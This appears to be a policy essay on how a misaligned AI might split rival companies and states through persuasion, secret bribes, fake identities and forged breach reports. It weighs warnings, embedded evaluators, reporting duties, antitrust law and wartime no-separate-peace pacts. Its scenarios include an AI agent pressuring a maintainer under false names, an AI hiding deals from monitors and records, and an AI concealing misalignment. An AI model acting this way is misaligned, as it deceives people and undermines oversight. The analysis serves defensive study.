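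In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) used a separate AI, which saw only the conversation, to detect a chatbot's tricks. When it detected one, a cartoon dog barked and asked the user to think again. The 150 participants, in five groups of 30, planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used tricks at ten set points. For instance, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative.

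| Type of warning | How often people followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing beforehand, plus writing an example of a trick | 59.3% |
| Alert during the chat that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the alert that users could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. The two briefings may well have helped, since each came with a drop of about 12 percentage points, but groups of 30 are too small to show this with confidence. Making people write a reply to the alert had no detectable extra benefit.

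Participants could click a flag beside any message they thought was manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged any of the ten tricks. The group that resisted best flagged hardly more than the group with no warning. Most tests of prebunking quiz people on recognising tricks, so they may miss some of the ways a warning can help.

The detector made mistakes even though some of the tricks were fairly blatant, such as the chatbot claiming to remember the smell of bread. In the group with alerts they could dismiss, it missed about 1.3 of the 10 planned tricks and raised about 4 false alarms over the 18 replies that were supposed to be harmless. These error rates are tolerable when a third of the replies contain a trick, but real manipulation would presumably be much rarer. If only 10 in every 1,000 replies were manipulative, the detector would raise about 9 correct alarms and more than 220 false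 ones at the same error rates, and most users would soon ignore the alerts.

### What a halved effect leaves

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the chatbot's intent reduced its persuasive effect from 12.6 points to 6.3. If the effects of separate conversations added up, two conversations with the disclosure would move somebody as far as one without it. No study has tested whether they do. A second conversation might have less effect because the person has already heard the best arguments, or more because they have come to trust the chatbot.

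Still, an AI can easily hold a second conversation, so a warning that only doubles the number of conversations it needs would not delay it for long. Companies in a pact may gain more by controlling when these conversations happen. They could agree, for example, that executives will talk to an AI system about leaving the pact only when a colleague is present. Governments could hardly impose such a rule on voters, who talk to chatbots whenever they like.

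Warnings may also weaken as people get used to them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise this possibility, as do Smith and colleagues, but neither team could examine it because their participants each had only one conversation. Someone who sees the same notice above every chat, including hundreds of harmless ones, may stop reading it before the one where it matters.

### When nobody knows what the AI wants

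Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could disclose their chatbot's intent because they had written its instructions. They recommend that regulators make such disclosures binding and open to audit, since a campaign could lie about its purpose. An auditor could catch that lie by reading the instructions, but a misaligned AI's real goal might not appear in its instructions. A company could truthfully disclose that it had told its AI to summarise the news about a rival, without knowing that the AI was choosing the stories most likely to start a quarrel.

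Accurate disclosures of this kind might even do harm, since people who had learned to look for a notice of persuasive intent could take its absence as a sign of safety. The experiments don't test this, because every disclosure in them was complete and true.

Allies might discover an AI's hidden goal by comparing what it has told each of them. Suppose two companies use the same AI system as an adviser, and it tells each that the other is preparing to break their agreement. Each conversation could look reasonable on its own. If the companies had agreed beforehand to share whatever the AI told them about each other, they could at least notice that it had made the same accusation against both. The AI could respond by misleading only one of them, so the companies would still need to check accusations directly.

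### From changing opinions to abandoning allies

None of these experiments asked people to abandon an ally. The political experiments most closely resemble the use of a wedge issue, and the bookshop experiment most closely resembles buying someone off, but none tested planting a false suspicion about a partner. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently when an AI tries to change a factual belief rather than a political attitude, and "your partner has already defected" is a factual claim.

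The participants also had little to lose, whereas an executive who wrongly dismisses a report that a partner has defected could lose a great deal. Fear of that loss might make executives easier to manipulate than people taking a survey. But executives can consult colleagues and contact the partner before they act, and they usually know more about the subject.

An AI might also hide from its target that it is an AI. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, a person who looks after a program and decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, but one refusal doesn't show how often such pressure would fail. The experiments on warnings didn't test this tactic, and a notice on a chatbot's screen can't protect somebody who believes the messages come from other people.

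In such a case, an honest label might be useful. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label made no difference because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, and they say their results may not apply where people don't know this. An AI using false names would not label itself, so its targets would need another way to find out who is writing to them. If three people at different companies wrote to an executive that a partner was about to break a pact, they would look like independent witnesses, but all three could be the same AI. The executive should call each of them on a number obtained from somewhere other than their messages before treating them as separate sources.

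## Promises among AI companies, and an offer made to only one of them

A warning did little to stop people in the bookshop experiment from choosing the books a chatbot promoted, and a warning might do as little to stop a company that wanted what an AI offered. A pact could leave the company worse off for accepting. AI companies have not signed a pact against an AI that tries to divide them, but since 2018 they have made several public promises about what they will do as AI becomes more dangerous.

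| Promise | Who made it | What triggers action | Who checks | Main cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter clause, 2018 | OpenAI | A careful rival comes close to building very capable AI | OpenAI | Reputation |
| Pause pledge, 2023 to February 2026 | Anthropic | Safeguards fall behind the models | Mainly Anthropic | Reputation |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | A model's risks pass a limit its developer has set | Mainly the developer | Reputation |
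| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI | None, since access is meant to be continuous | Outside evaluators | A critical report |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | None, since the controls always apply | A separate auditor for each company | Reputation |

### Promises that each company interprets for itself

In its charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that outperforms people at most paid work, would leave no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

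No rival promised anything in return, and OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safe enough and close enough. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as a reason to expect cooperation instead of a race. But the company left the promise out of the new principles it published in April 2026, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by the promise.

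The clause could even help an AI that divides people. If the AI secretly helped one company get ahead, and that company seemed responsible, OpenAI might stop competing with the company and support it without knowing about the AI's help.

In May 2024, 16 companies made joint promises at a summit in Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its models and to set limits on the risks it would accept. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model it could not keep within those limits.

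Tech Monitor reported that the companies did not agree on a common definition of the limits. Two of them could keep the same promise while accepting quite different risks. At the previous summit, four developers had agreed to let government testers examine their models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 report that three of them had not yet given access. Anthropic, which had signed in Seoul, later argued that governments needed to enforce transparency about the companies' plans.

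Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how easily a company can change such a promise. The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the change abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop.

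Anthropic had an understandable reason for making its promise to pause depend on having a lead, since a company that pauses alone may lose the lead to a less careful one. But an AI trying to divide the companies could exploit that condition, because a false report that a rival had caught up would be enough to remove Anthropic's reason to pause.

Anthropic could still choose to wait after dropping the pledge. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a good part of its lead of several months. A company can sincerely choose a delay that sets it back, but other companies cannot rely on it to do so again.

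### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Partly in response, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading AI company give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and he wanted governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which it could do alone.

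The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to adopt evaluators with the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

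On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will receive unreleased models, training data and other internal material, depending on what each is studying. But many AI safety researchers told NPR that this fell well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages.

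These limits would matter if an executive had secretly accepted an AI's offer. An engineer who found out could not discuss it privately with Apollo unless OpenAI had approved the engineer beforehand, because Apollo would otherwise have to involve the company first. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, as Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

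OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given evaluators the full access it promised. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Accenture might hesitate to publish something that could end such a large contract.

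Anthropic also slowed some of its own work. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described these steps alongside proposals for legislation. The company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin. However, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Companies could strengthen other promises by repeating them in such documents.

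### The White House accord

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee make sure that staff fix any problems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

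Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common auditor or single testing method. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a passage that makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". So the accord looks more like six separate promises than a mutual one. Under its reported terms, no company commits to doing anything if another breaks its word.

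The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They could use these meetings for the kind of open discussion that helped Cason and Mui's subordinates.

None of these promises appears to cover an AI that exploits rivalry between companies. OpenAI's charter addressed the risk that companies racing each other would neglect safety, and Amodei's September essay raised the danger of AIs acting together against people. Neither risk depends on an AI making one company an offer at the others' expense.

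Apollo's work at OpenAI probably comes closest. It will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. A secret offer to an employee might count as such behaviour. But Apollo is studying only OpenAI, so it might miss a scheme whose purpose was clear only from comparing two companies' records.

### Petitions that bind nobody

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, but none of them promised to slow anything down themselves.

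The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, was more demanding. Its signatories called for a ban on developing AI that surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who served in senior posts under Presidents Obama and Biden.

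Signing a petition creates no further duty, so there is nothing to breach. But these petitions may still make it a little harder for an AI to divide people. An AI trying to turn the control of AI into a quarrel between left and right would have to explain why Bannon and Rice had asked for the same thing. The employees' letter also showed staff at each company that many employees at other companies shared their worries.

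Non-binding messages helped Cason and Mui's subordinates too, but those players were saying what they would do next, whereas the employees were asking a government to act. A letter in which the employees promised to report any AI that asked them to conceal something would be closer to the messages that worked.

### An offer worth four units

Suppose several companies sign a pact to refuse secret help from AIs. A misaligned AI then offers one of them a research breakthrough worth 4 units (an invented figure) in return for quietly giving it more computing power. If the other companies find out, which has probability d, they impose a penalty of P units. Accepting brings the company 4 − dP units on average and refusing brings it nothing, so the company does better to refuse if dP is greater than 4.

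The penalty must exceed 8 if the chance of detection is one in two, and 40 if it is one in ten. These figures assume that the company keeps the breakthrough even if it is caught. If the other companies can also take the breakthrough away, accepting brings 4(1 − d) − dP, so a smaller penalty is enough.

| Chance of detection (d) | Penalty needed if the company keeps the breakthrough | Penalty needed if it loses the breakthrough when caught |
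|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 36 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 196 |

Taking the breakthrough away helps a lot if detection is likely, but otherwise hardly helps. It may also be impossible, since engineers cannot easily forget an idea.

If one unit is the value of a month's lead over rivals, a penalty of 40 is worth more than three years' lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called a delay of six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It's hard to imagine a voluntary pact with a penalty worth three years' lead.

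Suppose the companies settle for a penalty of 20 units. If the chance of detection is 0.5, the AI would have to offer more than 10 units to win one of them over. If it hides the deal well enough to lower the chance to 0.1, it only needs to offer slightly more than 2. A capable AI may find it easier to conceal a bribe than to offer a bigger one. It could speak to a single executive, keep the conversation out of the company's records, and make its breakthrough look like the work of the company's own researchers.

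Raising the penalty also makes companies less willing to sign. If an honest company has a 2 percent chance of being wrongly convicted, it loses 0.8 units on average by joining a pact with a penalty of 40. With a penalty of 200, it would lose 4 units on average, as much as the bribe is worth. The AI could raise the chance of a wrongful conviction by forging evidence. A large penalty may also fail to deter a company if the AI's help would make it too strong to punish, much as Kibaki could ignore his partners once he held Kenya's presidency.

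The company would also suffer if the AI later got out of control, but it would share that harm with everyone else while keeping the breakthrough to itself. If the expected harm were 30 units spread evenly over ten companies, the company that accepted would bear 3 and still come out 1 unit ahead. With a detection chance of 0.1, a penalty of 10 would deter a company that takes this harm into account, while one that ignores it would require a penalty of 40. So a warning that convinced executives of the danger would not by itself stop them from accepting, but it could make a weak pact sufficient.

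### A duty to report offers

The pact could require companies to report every offer they receive, including those they refuse. The other companies would then know that an AI was trying to bargain and could look for signs of this in their own systems. But a company that intends to accept an offer will also not report it. The requirement would help catch such a company mainly if it gave other people inside the company a reason to speak up.

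Suppose each person who knows about a secret deal has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If k people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 10 percent for one person, 41 percent for five and 65 percent for ten. With five people, the penalty needed to deter the deal falls from 40 to just under 10. People in a small team influence each other, so the real gain would probably be smaller. Still, a company could promise that no executive may give an AI more computing power without approval from several people in different departments, any of whom could go directly to an outside evaluator. OpenAI's present rules for evaluators would discourage this.

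The other companies could also reward a company for reporting. If the reward is R, a company does better by refusing when R + dP is greater than 4. With a penalty of 20 and a detection chance of 0.1, any reward above 2 would be enough. But companies might invent offers, or coax their own AI into making one, to collect the reward, so the pact would have to pay only after an evaluator had examined the original records.

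The other companies would also need proof that the reporting company had refused the offer. Landeo and Spier's experiments suggest that without such proof, the report might discourage them. An evaluator could provide it by confirming that the AI's access had not changed.

Deciding which offers a company must report is also difficult. An AI that proposes a way to make training 20 percent cheaper is doing what its developer built it to do, and no company could report every useful suggestion. The duty to report could cover any offer that depends on hiding something from colleagues or evaluators, weakening a safeguard, or breaking the pact. An executive could apply that test without knowing whether the AI was misaligned.

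A promise to report such offers would not expose an AI that never makes one. An AI that several companies use for research could work harder for one of them, and that company would see good results and have nothing to report. To detect this, an evaluator would have to give the AI similar tasks at each company and compare how well it did.

### Whether competition law allows such a pact

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids rivals to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output. If a court decided that restricting output was the agreement's only purpose, the companies' safety reasons would probably not make it lawful. By October 2026, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, as Koenig (2026)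 reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies from new ones. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes other current and former officials who doubt that companies need an exemption to cooperate on safety. David Lawrence, a former official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*.

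A duty to report secret offers should be much easier to defend under competition law than a joint slowdown. In 2014, American agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without raising competition concerns, if they left out details such as prices and business plans. A report that an AI had offered an engineer better code in exchange for switching off its monitoring looks like information of this kind. The companies could send such reports to an outside body, which would remove commercial details before sharing the reports.

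A duty to refuse offers is riskier because the companies would be agreeing to give up something that might improve their products. Clubic gives the example of European carmakers that worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. An AI pact would resemble that agreement less if it forbade only offers that require secrecy or weaker safeguards, and left companies free to compete over every other use of AI.

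If the companies penalized a rival by jointly cutting it off from shared computers, it might also accuse them of a boycott. The companies could ask the Justice Department to review the plan before signing it. Its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, said in September that any leading AI company with a concern would get a meeting. But the department's approval would not prevent private lawsuits.

### Companies that do not sign

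If six companies sign a pact and a seventh does not, the AI can take its offer to the seventh. Suppose each of the six would refuse with probability 0.99 and the outsider with probability 0.5. If they decide independently, the chance that all seven refuse is about 0.47. Making the six certain to refuse would raise that chance only to 0.5, so after a point the signatories gain more from recruiting the outsider than from tightening their own rules.

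However, a company outside the pact may be a less useful partner. An AI that wanted to design a stronger successor might need one of the few companies with enough computing power and skilled staff, and the pact would make those companies harder to win over. Amodei estimates that American models are up to 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the AI could lose time by going to a Chinese company. These disadvantages matter little if the AI only needs somewhere to run.

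The American Conservative quotes Amodei as preferring regulation because it also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". American law could not compel companies in other countries, whose governments would need their own agreement. Critics also fear that established companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Freedom Bunker reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, that Amodei has written pages about aligning AI but none about aligning the officials who would control it.

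A small company could meet a duty to report secret offers without hiring many lawyers, so this part of a pact need not favour the largest companies. The signatories could also offer outsiders an incentive to join, such as access to shared testing facilities. They would be unwise to share their warnings only with members, because an outsider unaware of the AI's earlier offers would be easier to fool.

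### Deals worth making

Some deals with a misaligned AI could make people safer. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris argued in *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) that developers might offer such an AI something in return for admitting its misalignment or working for them honestly. For example, if a company promised not to delete an AI, the AI might reveal a flaw it had hidden in the company's security software. If a pact banned all deals, companies would lose this information, and the AI could bargain only with companies willing to break the pact.

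The companies could allow such deals as long as each company discloses its own. The company in the example would tell its evaluators what the AI had revealed and what it had received in return. If the AI had promised two companies incompatible things, the evaluators could find out by comparing the agreements.

But an AI might have an honest reason to want secrecy. Once other developers learned what it had confessed, they might retrain similar models to remove the same goals, including models that had been offered no protection. The pact could let a small group of evaluators approve a deal and withhold its details from rival companies for a fixed period. Someone outside the company that benefits would then know about the deal from the start, and the company could still keep its promise to the AI.

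## Agreements between rival states, and a false report of a breach

If every American company refused an AI's offer, the AI could still make it abroad, so rival states would need to make promises too. The closest states have come to a pact against division is the wartime promise not to make a separate peace. Each ally promises not to settle with the enemy on its own, because the enemy could then turn its whole army on the rest.

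### Promises not to make a separate peace

Allies in the two world wars made three well-known promises of this kind.

| Declaration | What each government promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and Russia, September 1914 | Not to conclude peace separately, or demand peace terms without the others' agreement | Russia made a separate peace in March 1918 |
| Britain and France, March 1940 | Not to negotiate or conclude an armistice or peace treaty except by mutual agreement | France signed an armistice 86 days later |
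| Declaration by United Nations, January 1942 (26 governments at first) | To use its full resources against the enemies it was at war with, and make no separate armistice or peace | The major powers kept it until Germany and Japan surrendered in 1945 |

In 1915, during the First World War, Germany used a Danish businessman to sound out Tsar Nicholas II, whose government had made the promise, but he refused a separate peace. The ministers who replaced him in March 1917 kept fighting. A month later Germany let Vladimir Lenin cross its territory on his way home from Switzerland, knowing that he wanted Russia out of the war. His Bolsheviks, who had never signed the promise and saw no reason to honour it, seized power in November and made peace the following March. Lenin's journey was only one cause of that peace, because Russia was already exhausted. But a divider can get round a pact by helping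 to replace the leaders who signed it, and an AI might do so by assisting a candidate who had campaigned against the pact.

France broke the 1940 promise because its army was collapsing. Its prime minister, Paul Reynaud, asked Britain to release France from the agreement. The British cabinet first said France could ask for terms if it sent its fleet to British ports, then set this aside and offered a union of the two countries. The French cabinet did not accept, Reynaud resigned, and his successor, Philippe Pétain, asked for an armistice. Some ministers wanted to fight on from North Africa, but most no longer thought more fighting could save France.

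Wording cannot explain why the 1942 promise lasted, since the 1940 text was the strictest of the three. The 1942 allies were losing when they signed, but within about a year they had good reason to expect victory if they stayed together. The United States was also sending its partners weapons and food, so they were already benefiting from the alliance. In January 1943 President Roosevelt announced that the allies would accept only unconditional surrender, which left a German envoy with little to bargain over. Hitler had already broken one treaty with the Soviet Union by invading it, so Stalin had little reason to trust another offer from him.

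The 1942 declaration also avoided a serious disagreement. The Soviet Union wanted to stay at peace with Japan, and the declaration required it to fight only the enemies it was already at war with. A pact against an AI could similarly commit each state to what it is able to do, instead of requiring the same promise from all of them.

### Suspicion between allies

The allies kept the promise but still suspected each other. In March 1945 American intelligence officers met an SS general, Karl Wolff, in Switzerland to discuss the surrender of German forces in Italy. The United States told the Soviet government about the contact but would not let Soviet officers attend. On 3 April Stalin wrote to Roosevelt that the Germans had agreed to open the western front in return for easier peace terms. No such deal existed, and Roosevelt replied that he resented Stalin's informers for their "vile misrepresentations".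 The two leaders could reach each other at any time, but Stalin had no way to check the denial. A Soviet general was present when the German forces in Italy surrendered at the end of April.

That same month the SS leader Heinrich Himmler offered to surrender to the western allies alone. President Truman and Winston Churchill refused, and promptly told Stalin about both the offer and their refusal. A duty between states to report an AI's offers ought to work the same way.

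Britain had faced a more dangerous uncertainty in July 1940, when it could not verify French leaders' promise that Germany would never get their fleet. Fearing an invasion if the promise failed, Britain attacked French warships at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria and killed almost 1,300 sailors. When German troops came for the ships at Toulon in 1942, French crews sank them, as promised. Britain may have judged the risk sensibly on what it knew, but it attacked a country that meant to keep its word.

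### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are rivals, and they have promised each other much less than wartime allies do. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a first round of AI talks in Switzerland in 2024 that went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. In November 2024 the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

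Talks between the US and China resumed in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments. In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where China's State Council writes "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that, more importantly, neither text makes clear which incidents would count or what the governments would tell each other.

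The Chinese and US governments also put the dialogue in different contexts. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a first session had already taken place as part of the trade negotiations. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson then said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Trump told a summit in Shenzhen in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". An AI could use this disagreement to divide people by repeatedly asking each government's supporters who should write the rules.

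The United States and China were both cooperating and competing in the weeks around that summit. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

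According to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* from VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, no written statement from the talks included that agreement. In the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says only that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Like the handover in Malaysia, an unwritten promise leaves each side free to remember it differently. It is also unclear whether the incident channel was working by early December.

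Suppose an AI running on American servers broke into a Chinese power company and left signs that the US government had ordered the attack. American officials could use the channel to deny this within minutes. But a guilty government would deny it too, so a denial alone should do little to reassure China. The call would be more useful if the Americans also handed over technical records, identified the servers and offered to let Chinese experts examine them.

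Such a break-in would probably qualify for the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an autonomous AI's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. He adds that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If he is right, a government would not have to report a secret offer from an AI, because the offer would do no visible harm. Adding such offers to the list of incidents would be easy, but a government that meant to accept one would not report it.

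The channel may survive quarrels over other subjects. The two militaries held talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November, and their officers met in Shanghai to discuss safety at sea during the week of the new chip restrictions, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Officials who already know each other would find it easier to ask an awkward question when a strange report arrives, even though these meetings do not settle any dispute.

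### A proposal to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a much more demanding agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks until developers could build it safely, which could take decades. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long argued that superintelligence could kill everyone.

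The proposal would limit the computing used to train a model, measured in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that chips carry out. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need its approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would be strict even by 2025 standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from that year, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The coalition would also forbid some research into better training methods, because they can produce a more capable model with the same computing.

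To verify the limits, the coalition would track AI chips from the factory onwards and search for existing ones through company reports, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The limit may be this low because 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming each does roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so the chip limit protects the upper threshold much better than the lower one.

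Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, that nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would need, and that progress in AI could make the plan less effective. The halt would also give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, impose costs on industry, create some openings for authoritarian abuse and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. But they think a halt by one country would achieve little. An American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

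The inspections would be the most valuable part against an AI that divides states, because an accused state could use them to prove its innocence. Chip monitoring would also make some bribes harder to deliver. If an AI asked a government for enough chips to train a successor, the government would have to get them past inspectors who count chips. However, the coalition would still allow companies to run existing models, and one of those could be the AI causing the trouble. An AI could also cause division over the terms of the halt without lying, by reminding American voters that they were giving up a lead and Chinese officials that they were agreeing to stay in second place.

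### A report arrives

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, two states have agreed to such a halt, and one thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other is secretly breaking it. An intelligence report then describes a hidden data centre. Reports like this appear in 90 percent of breaches, but also in 20 percent of cases where the other state is innocent, because analysts make mistakes.

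Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 would be breaches, and 90 of those would produce a report. The other 900 would involve no breach, but 180 of them would still produce a report. So 90 of the 270 reports would be true, and a state that receives one should raise its estimate of the chance of a breach from 10 percent to about 33 percent.

| Evidence | Number of the 100 breaches that produce it | Number of the 900 innocent cases that produce it | Chance of a breach after seeing it |
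|---|---|---|---|
| Report, when nobody forges any | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Report, when an AI forges one in half the cases that would otherwise have none | 95 | 540 | 15% |
| Report, when an AI can make it appear equally often either way | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| Inspection that finds a breach | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Inspection that finds nothing | 10 | 855 | 1% |

If an AI can produce a report of a breach just as easily whether or not the other state is cheating, the report should not change the estimate of how likely cheating is, however convincing it looks. People find this hard to accept when they are looking at a detailed satellite photograph. But a state that ignored every report would miss real breaches.

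An inspection helps because it is less likely to raise a false alarm. In the example, it catches 90 percent of breaches and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of innocent cases, so a positive finding raises the estimated probability of a breach from 10 percent to 67 percent. The accused state still has a one in three chance of being innocent, so the pact should require a second inspection before any punishment. If a genuine report has already raised the estimate to 33 percent before the first inspection, a positive finding raises it to 90 percent and a clean one lowers it to 5 percent. These last two figures assume that the report and the inspection do not share the same errors.

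Whether a state should break the agreement at 33 percent depends on what it could lose by waiting. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, a race could provoke a war, and a state that lost control of the system would be in as much danger as its rivals.

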